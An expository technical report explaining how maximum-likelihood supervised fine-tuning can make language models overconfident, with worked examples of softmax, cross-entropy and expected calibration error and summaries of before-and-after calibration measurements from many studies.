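# Optimism bias in maximum-likelihood training of language models, and how confidence calibration can correct it

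## Next-token probabilities, likelihood training and calibration

Large language models write text one small piece, or token, at a time, and assign a probability to every token that could come next. To turn a general-purpose model into an assistant, or into a specialist in a field such as mathematics, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give higher probability to a fixed set of example responses, called demonstrations. SFT can make the model overconfident. For example, it may give its answers a probability of 0.95 when only 80% of them are right. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault as "over-optimism", a term from reinforcement learning, where a program that learns from a fixed dataset can overestimate the value of choices the data barely cover. This report does not address the other meaning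 of "optimism bias", the tendency of models to rate favourable outcomes as too likely, which *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found in 14 of 16 models.

### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, "learning" could be a single token but is more commonly two, "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3), and at each step it scores all of them as candidates for the next position. The scores depend on the context, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far.

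The raw score of a token is its logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Take the context "The capital of France is" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens:

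| Token | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.60 | 0.831 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.39 | 0.112 |
| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.041 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

The probabilities add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. They depend only on the differences between logits, and so does the model's confidence. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the last column unchanged.

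The entropy of the last column, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is about 0.60 here, using natural logarithms as in all the examples. The maximum for a four-token vocabulary is 1.39, when all four tokens are equally likely, and the entropy would be zero if the model put all the probability on "Paris".

To generate text, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

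$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each token in a twenty-token response has a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of only 0.36.

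### Training on demonstrations

In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Llama 3. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same next-token loss to carefully made question-and-answer examples. Human experts usually write these examples, though a stronger model can also write them. SFT uses far fewer examples than pre-training uses documents. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a range of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if the quality is high.

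The standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one demonstration it is

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Minimising this sum maximises the probability of the demonstration, which is why the method is called maximum-likelihood training. The sum includes only the tokens in the response. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the prompt asks for the square of 2, and training computes the loss only on the response, "The result is 4."

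If the demonstrated token in the French example is "Paris", its contribution to the loss is −log 0.831, or 0.185. The contribution would be 0.69 if the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The loss is therefore large when the model puts nearly all its probability on other tokens. It remains above zero for any probability below 1. At 0.99 it is still 0.01, and raising the probability further would reduce it.

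The NLL is a special case of cross-entropy, a general measure of how badly a predicted distribution $p$ fits a target distribution $q$:

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_{v} q(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With a single demonstration, the target is "one-hot", meaning it puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other, so only the demonstrated token's term remains. For the four-token example, the sum is −(1 × log 0.831 + 0 × log 0.112 + 0 × log 0.041 + 0 × log 0.015), which is 0.185 again. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) therefore describes SFT as a classification problem at each position of the response, with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

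The one-hot target is a crude description of language because it treats "Lyon", which is wrong, exactly like "the", which could begin the correct answer "the city of Paris". This would not matter with enough data, but real fine-tuning sets are far from unlimited. If experts continue the same context with "Paris" 80% of the time and "the" 20% of the time, the loss averaged over many demonstrations is lowest when the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The distribution that would minimise a loss in one context given unlimited data is called its population optimum. For the NLL, this is the true distribution, which makes the NLL a "proper" loss. Zeng and colleagues similarly show that the expected SFT loss is smallest when the model reproduces the expert's own distribution over responses.

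### Confidence and calibration

Confidence, in the basic sense, is the probability a model gives to its prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of many predictions together. A single prediction at 0.8 that turns out wrong is no evidence of a fault.

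No finite test can check the condition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

There are $n$ predictions in $M$ groups, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in group $m$. Here is an invented test of 100 questions:

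| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115. Papers often report this as 11.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This number doesn't show the direction of the error. The model above is overconfident in two groups and slightly underconfident in the third, but all three gaps count as positive. Researchers usually show the direction by plotting each group's accuracy against its confidence in a "reliability diagram". The number also depends on how the predictions are grouped, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide group.

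Most importantly, ECE and accuracy can change independently. The model in the table gets 67 questions right. Suppose that more training raises this to 75 but also pushes every confidence to 0.99. Its ECE then doubles to 0.24 even though its accuracy has improved. A model that gets the same 67 right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.67 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for all of them. A training method that improves test scores may therefore not improve calibration, and a low ECE does not by itself make a model's confidence informative.

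### Tokens, answers and stated confidence

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token such as "B", and the token's probability is a natural measure of the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for free text, because it can mean at least three things.

The first is token probability, the only one of the three that the NLL acts on directly. It measures how likely a token is to come next, not how likely it is to be acceptable. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) illustrates the difference with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. After a phrase ending in "is not", where "airplane" is a sensible continuation, the model gives it a probability of only 0.0055. The probability is low because many other words would also be sensible there, and they all share a total probability of 1. Adjusting for the number of acceptable continuations raises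 the estimate to 0.58. In the matching phrase with "is", where "airplane" makes no sense, the adjusted estimate is 0.001.

The second is the probability of a whole answer. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, but users rarely care about the exact wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sample 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning. They take the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70. The model is calibrated in this sense if the largest group is correct on about 70% of questions with that confidence.

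Third, a model can state its confidence in words, for instance by writing "I am 80% sure". It generates this statement like any other text. The "80" is a token with its own probability, perhaps 0.99, and nothing in the generation process ties the stated number to the probability of the answer.

A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses but not in another. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites earlier evidence, limited to short answers, that some models' confidence is reliable over groups of answers with the same meaning but not over tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated over meanings when they answer in a word or a sentence, and that many models lose this calibration after further training or when they write out their reasoning first. However, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model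 Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that existing measures of answer-level confidence are systematically miscalibrated, and that dividing all logits by one well-chosen number, the temperature, improves them. These results may be compatible, since Nakkiran and colleagues' finding depends heavily on the type of model and the style of answer.

The evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), cites one study in which models trained on human preferences stated confidence that was more reliable than their underlying probabilities. It also cites an extensive study of models such as GPT-4 that found their stated confidence was too high. Researchers who claim that a training method "improves calibration" therefore need to say whether they measured stated confidence or the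 model's underlying probabilities.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its choices. Its terms carry over to text generation quite easily, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows. The state is the context. An action is the choice of the next token, and its effect is fully predictable: the new state is the old context with that token at the end. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is simply its next-token distribution. (This is why the formulas above use the letter $\pi$, the usual symbol for a policy.)

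The reward is a number that measures how good the outcome is. For mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a correct final result and 0 for every intermediate step. A token in the middle of a solution therefore has no reward of its own, but it can make later success more or less likely, and the Q-value reflects this. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected future reward after taking that action. The state value is the expected future reward before an action is chosen. In the simplest definition, it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by each action's probability under the policy.

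Suppose a model is halfway through a word problem and the next token will be either "multiply" or "add". It reaches the correct result 90% of the time after writing "multiply" and 20% of the time after writing "add", so the Q-values are 0.9 and 0.2. If the policy gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the state value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The probability of "add" (0.4) is how likely the model is to write it, whereas its Q-value (0.2) is how likely the model is to reach the correct result after writing it.

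Supervised fine-tuning has states, actions and a policy, but it does not score the model's own attempts. Zeng and colleagues relate it to behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert from a fixed dataset and cannot collect new data. The loss does penalise a model for being sure of a token that the expert did not write, but only in contexts from the demonstrations. The model is never told, for example, that only 70 of the 100 answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9 were right. This leaves open how training only on what an expert wrote can make a model's confidence match its reliability.

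## How fixed demonstrations produce overconfidence

The NLL is a proper loss, so with unlimited data, a model that minimises it should match the true distribution and be calibrated. But fine-tuned models are often miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but ECE by 13.1%. Comparing unlimited data with a single demonstration helps explain how a proper loss can have this result.

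### Unlimited data and a single demonstration

Take one context. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's distribution. The average loss over unlimited demonstrations is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_v q(v) \log p(v) = -\sum_v q(v) \log q(v) + \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first part is the entropy of $q$, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $p$ is from $q$. Since $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

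$$\sum_v q(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \le \sum_v q(v) \left( \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - 1 \right) = \sum_v \left( p(v) - q(v) \right) \le 0$$

where the sums cover the tokens with $q(v)$ above zero. The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is therefore zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, which makes $q$ the population optimum.

Suppose good writers continue a context with token A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The population optimum is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a model that reaches it is calibrated in this context because it gives A a confidence of 0.5 and A comes next half of the time.

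But suppose the fine-tuning set contains this context only once, followed by A. The training loss is then just minus the logarithm of A's probability:

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Training loss (one demonstration, A) | Average loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.54 |
| 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.01 | 2.64 |

The model in the bottom row fits the dataset best, even though it fits new text worst. Assigning A a probability of 1 would give the best possible fit to the dataset.

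*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a general version of this for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and has enough parameters to fit the data. If a context occurs ten times, followed by A five times, B three times and C twice, training moves the differences between their logits towards fixed values, such as log(5/3), or 0.51, for A and B. A token that never follows the context has a target probability of zero, which the softmax cannot produce from finite logits, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. In a context that occurs only once, every token except the demonstrated one has a target probability of zero.

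Thrampoulidis considers it very unlikely that every context in a large corpus would have only one observed continuation, because contexts recur. Fine-tuning sets come much closer to this, because each context includes the whole prompt. Two demonstrations share a context only if they answer the same prompt and begin with the same words.

Base models can be well calibrated even though most long contexts in pre-training are also unique, so having one sample per context cannot fully explain overconfidence. They can be calibrated because a network does not learn a separate distribution for every context. If it treats ten similar contexts alike, and writers continued five of them with A, three with B and two with C, its best single prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), even though no context occurs twice. The network starts to become overconfident when it learns to tell the ten contexts apart and memorises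 how each one continues.

### Repeated passes and growing logits

Memorisation is much easier when training repeats the data. During the first pass (or "epoch"), the model predicts each demonstration before training on it, so the loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new text. From the second pass on, it predicts text it has already trained on. Developers often make several passes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for Olmo 3, two to three for DeepSeek-R1 and fifteen for LIMO, a model trained on a small curated set.

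The loss on held-out demonstrations, which the model never trains on, can start to rise within a few epochs. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the held-out loss on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that it began to rise after about two epochs on datasets from four customers of Baseten, the company where they work. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not stop it from rising with further epochs.

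The training loss meanwhile keeps falling. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. With unlimited data, the target for A averages 0.5, so the average derivative for A's logit is zero once the model gives A a probability of 0.5. With a single demonstration, the target is 1, so the derivative is −0.5 at that same point and still −0.01 at a probability of 0.99, and training continues to raise A's logit.

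Enlarging all the logits is an easy way to reduce the loss further. If A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, A's probability is 0.67. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.87, and doubling them again raises it to 0.98. The loss on the demonstration falls from 0.41 to 0.14 and then to 0.02. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so the model's top prediction is no more accurate.

Guo and colleagues described this process in image classifiers in 2017. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the NLL further by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the network's probabilities on test images got worse late in training, as measured by NLL, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to larger networks and weaker regularisation (techniques that discourage a close fit to the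 training data), but did not claim to have shown that these cause it.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in three newer models, two image classifiers and a Llama3-8B fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. By the end of training, one classifier was almost as confident on images it had been unsure about early on as on images that were easy for it from the start, so its confidence was of little use for identifying doubtful predictions.

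There can be a strong incentive to keep training a language model on the same demonstrations, because its accuracy can improve even as its loss on new ones rises. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for the same number of updates on datasets of different sizes. After one pass over 51,200 worked solutions, it averaged 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks. After 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, it averaged 39%. By then its top prediction matched every demonstrated token in a sample of the training data. Loss on held-out demonstrations had risen substantially and the entropy of its predictions had fallen, so its predictions had become more confident even though they fitted new demonstrations less well. Part of the gain in accuracy came from the model completing more of its responses, 24% after the single pass and about 89% after the 32 passes.

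Repetition does not always improve accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues found no improvement in judged quality beyond about two epochs, and in *Don't Repeat Yourself* the third epoch gave the worst scores of the three tested. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports scores that improve with more epochs while held-out loss rises. In such cases, a developer who chooses the number of epochs by benchmark score will train well past the minimum held-out loss.

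### Noisy and non-unique demonstrations

A demonstrated token may be one of several good choices, or it may be a mistake. Neither would cause overconfidence if data were unlimited. If 10% of writers made the same mistake in some context, a model at the population optimum would give the mistaken token a probability of 0.1. It would sometimes repeat the mistake, but it would be a calibrated predictor of what these writers do. A model that memorises a single demonstration containing the mistake would instead give the mistaken token a probability close to 1.

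Noise therefore makes memorisation more harmful, but models also memorise clean data. O'Neill and colleagues trained on demonstrations that a model had revised until they passed an evaluation designed with the customer, so the data had no contradictory or mislabelled answers. The held-out loss still rose after about two epochs.

A model can be wrong without being overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model can produce falsehoods even if its training data contains only true statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that assigns a low probability to each of many dates will usually answer incorrectly, but it is not overconfident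 in any of them.

### Contexts that never occurred in training

The loss depends only on probabilities in training contexts, but all contexts share the same weights. In Thrampoulidis's simplified model, doubling the last layer's weights doubles the logits in every context, including those the data do not cover. Confidence that comes from memorising demonstrations can therefore carry over to questions the demonstrations do not help answer. This would fit the finding in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) that calibration worsened even in languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

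Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They treat test questions as coming from a different distribution than the demonstrations, and apply an earlier theorem that gives an upper limit on calibration error for the test distribution. The limit is higher when the network's features (the numbers it computes to represent a context) are more redundant, and earlier work found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. This is suggestive, but a higher limit does not mean the error is higher. The theorem also assumes that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution, which may not be true of real networks.

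The model's own output is another source of unfamiliar contexts. *RLSR* (2025) explains that SFT uses "teacher forcing", which means that the model always continues the demonstrated text during training. In use, it continues whatever it has just written. If it has a 1% chance at each position of writing something no good writer would, its chance of writing 200 tokens without such a slip is 0.99^200, or about 13%. After a slip, the context is unlike any demonstration, and training has done nothing to match the model's confidence to its reliability there. For example, after a wrong intermediate result in a calculation, the model may continue with the high confidence it learned from correct solutions.

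Kalai and colleagues caution against attributing too much to this, because in their analysis errors arise from fitting a distribution at all, whether or not the model writes one token at a time. But their argument is about how many false statements a model produces, and it does not rule out that the model's confidence is less reliable after a mistake.

### When minimising a proper loss yields calibration

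A model can be calibrated without matching the true distribution perfectly, which no real model does. But reaching the lowest loss possible for a given type of model doesn't guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model that can only draw an S-shaped curve of probabilities. The true probability in the example is a staircase with steps at 0, 0.5 and 1. The best-fitting curve is badly miscalibrated, even though it minimises a proper loss and the data are unlimited.

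Calibration depends on whether a simple correction to the model's confidence would reduce its loss. If only 60% of the yes-or-no predictions to which a model gives a confidence of 0.7 are right, their average loss is −(0.6 × log 0.7 + 0.4 × log 0.3), or 0.696. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 reduces it to 0.673. If 70% had been right, no replacement would have helped, because 0.7 would already be the population optimum for that group. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper loss (one with a single population optimum), a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its confidence alone can lower its expected loss. A model with this property, called local loss optimality, can still be far from the best possible loss.

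Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to language models whose answers are grouped by meaning. The correction is then a rule such as "whenever the largest group has a probability of 0.7, reduce the probability of every response in it". They prove that the model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pre-training already makes any such correction that the model could easily learn. They argue that the corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed over meanings.

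To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict that distribution for school mathematics problems. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models tended to be well calibrated. Prediction was hardest, and calibration was poor, when the models wrote out their reasoning first. However, the base models were underconfident in that case, so a distribution that is hard to predict does not always produce overconfidence.

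SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, so the theory also covers it and predicts that SFT can preserve calibration. In one comparison of models derived from Mistral-7B, the version with only SFT was better calibrated than one with additional preference training. But the loss in the theorem is the expected loss on new data, not the training loss. The two are almost the same in a single pass over a huge corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models usually stop training before the test loss rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue past that point to improve accuracy.

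This is the condition that fine-tuning is most likely to break. With a small dataset and many epochs, lowering the model's confidence could reduce the loss on new text but would increase the training loss, so training does not favor it. If the test loss rises, the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration, though the model is not necessarily miscalibrated, since its predictions can also get worse in other ways. The theory also requires test questions to resemble the training data, which is doubtful when developers fine-tune on a narrow set of tasks and users ask about other things.

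### Why demonstrations cannot show the model's own error rate

A model that has memorised the demonstrations gives each demonstrated token a probability near 1. Its predictions on the training set are nearly always right, so it is not overconfident there. The errors that would justify lower confidence occur only on other text.

A model might answer 95% of new arithmetic questions correctly but only 20% of new questions about birthdays. The demonstrations contain one correct answer to each training question, written in the same form for both subjects. Once the model has memorised these answers, the training loss does not show which subject it is worse at on new questions.

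The loss does not depend on whether the demonstrations are correct. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, and the model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% after training on correct solutions. The wrong solutions evidently contained useful reasoning, but minimizing the loss also raised the probability of their wrong final answers, just as it would have for correct answers.

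Held-out demonstrations solve part of the problem. For multiple-choice questions, developers can compare the model's choices with the expert's and calculate its accuracy at each level of confidence. This doesn't work for free text. If the expert wrote A and the model writes B, B may still be right, since in the running example 30% of good writers would choose B. To find out, someone has to grade the model's own answer, and a fixed set of demonstrations contains no such grades.

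## What has been measured before and after fine-tuning

Researchers measure how SFT affects calibration by testing models on questions with known answers before and after training. In most of these comparisons, a well-calibrated base model becomes overconfident after SFT. But in two studies that started with overconfident models, SFT made the models much better calibrated. The researchers in those studies blame reinforcement learning for the overconfidence.

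### Base models

Nakkiran and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of models before fine-tuning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models were well calibrated on short answers, and their calibration error was uncorrelated with their accuracy. A weak base model therefore gets more questions wrong but also gives its answers lower confidence. This matters because most fine-tuning experiments use small models.

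Base models that write out their reasoning appear underconfident partly because of how the researchers measured confidence. If 30 of 50 sampled solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 0.6, even though its most common answer is right. The most common answer is right on nearly every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

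### Multiple-choice tests after instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their reliability diagrams show the tuned versions becoming overconfident, whichever instruction data the developers used. However, developers often add preference training after SFT, so comparing released models does not isolate the effect of SFT.

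They also fine-tuned three base models, each on three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Tulu3Mixture and OpenHermes). All nine runs used the standard loss, but calibration on MMLU varied widely across models and datasets. Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.113 after training on Alpaca and 0.038 after OpenHermes, although its accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Gemma2-2B had an ECE of about 0.34 or 0.35 with all three datasets.

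The multilingual follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, has the clearest figures from before and after SFT. It uses two translated versions of MMLU-style tests: GlobalMMLU, with four options per question in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, with up to ten options in 29 languages. Confidence is the model's probability for an option, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. These are the averages over languages before and after training on OpenHermes:

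| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU | Gemma2-2B | 0.326 | 0.372 | 0.051 | 0.317 |
| GlobalMMLU | Mistral-7B | 0.354 | 0.372 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| GlobalMMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.431 | 0.439 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| MMLU-ProX | Gemma2-2B | 0.137 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 0.171 |
| MMLU-ProX | Mistral-7B | 0.238 | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
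| MMLU-ProX | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.192 | 0.259 | 0.143 | 0.159 |

Gemma2-2B changed the most. After training, its accuracy on GlobalMMLU was 0.37, and its average confidence was about 0.69 if it was overconfident at every level of confidence. The ECE of Llama-3.1-8B tripled on the same test, while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. ECE rose in all six rows after training on Tulu3Mixture.

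The Yoruba results show most directly that tuning can raise confidence without improving accuracy. The tuning demonstrations included no Yoruba, and the models' accuracy in the language stayed the same, but they became more confident.

Some results in the table don't fit this pattern. Mistral-7B became slightly better calibrated on MMLU-ProX, and the change for Llama-3.1-8B was small. Gemma2-2B's low starting ECE on MMLU-ProX is also less impressive given its accuracy of only 0.137, because a model with almost no knowledge will still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over the options.

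### Changes from epoch to epoch

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) follows individual outputs during the training of six models, from the older and smaller BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for English-Afrikaans translation, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving math word problems (GSM8K). After each of ten epochs, they compared the average log-probability of the tokens in each output with its value one epoch earlier.

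This measure of confidence rose in 51% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Without drift, it would rise in about half, so the upward drift is real for some combinations of model and task but slight for most. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, confidence rose without an improvement in quality in 45% of cases, and both rose in only 8%. These numbers overstate the problem, because an answer that was already perfect cannot improve, and rising confidence in it may be justified.

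Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in 51% of its SQuAD answers while their quality fell, and less confident in 12% while their quality rose. But over the same span, Flan-T5 became less confident in 80% of its translations as they improved.

The study measures overall calibration with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) rather than the ECE. To compute it, researchers discard outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of the rest. The PRR is 1 if the confidence scores rank the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 if they do no better than chance. Because it depends only on the ranking, the PRR would not change if the model's confidence in every output rose by the same amount.

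Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, the PRR got worse after SFT in 112 and better in 104. This near-even split may be partly an artefact. The twelve scores include average token probability, which is high when a model is sure, and average token entropy, which is high when it is unsure. For every model and task, the reported changes in PRR for these two scores are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For BART on SQuAD, they are +0.626 and −0.638. This would happen if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence. The same doubt applies to the study's finding that scores based on the consistency of repeated outputs shift towards underconfidence, because its example is a score that measures how much those outputs vary.

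After SFT, average token probability alone became a better guide to quality in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K. However, before SFT the models often did not attempt the task properly, so their confidence meant little. Measured from the first epoch, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of these declines were statistically significant. The study therefore gives little evidence that SFT systematically damages the ranking of outputs. It does show that the ranking can change quickly, since PRR fell by as much as 0.29 in one epoch.

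### Long generations

All the measurements so far attach one number to a whole answer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, instead study long passages, where there may be no right answer. They call a model entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

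Here $\hat{y}$ is text the model generates and $y$ is text from the true distribution $q$, in practice human writing. The left side is the entropy of the model's generations, which is the loss it would have if its probabilities were right. The right side is its actual loss on human text.

Suppose writers choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model with the same probabilities has an entropy of 0.50 and an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives the tokens 0.95 and 0.05 is overconfident, because its entropy of 0.20 is lower than its average loss of 0.64. A model whose entropy is higher than its average loss is underconfident.

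Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 passages for up to 1,024 tokens. Its entropy per token kept rising as the continuation got longer, while its loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Base models therefore become underconfident over long generations, and their text becomes less coherent.

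The gap between entropy and loss shrank slowly as models grew. It was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05 for ordinary text and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger would have a gap about 11% smaller for text and 50% smaller for code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that tokens that were rare in training are responsible, because generating one puts the model in an unfamiliar context where its predictions get worse. In their simplified model, the chance of generating a token that occurred exactly once among $m$ training tokens shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $\alpha$ describes how steeply token frequencies fall from common to rare. For text, $\alpha$ is about 1, so more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the chance shrinks as $m^{-1/3}$, close to the improvement they measured.

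These results complicate the idea that a model remains highly confident after a mistake, because base models, at least, become less sure on average as their errors accumulate. Instruction tuning, by contrast, lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and it left the largest Qwen2.5 model with too little entropy. The effect of model size was not consistent across families. Released instruction-tuned models have also often had other training besides SFT. Entropy calibration compares two averages, so a model could be well calibrated by this measure while being too sure of some tokens and not sure enough of others.

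### SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about SFT. They argue that SFT produces calibrated confidence because it is maximum-likelihood training, while reinforcement learning makes models overconfident because it maximises a reward.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70 of them. The NLL is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. But if it earns a reward of 1 for each right answer and gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its expected reward is

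$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest when $p$ is 1, so always answering "yes" earns the most reward, even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

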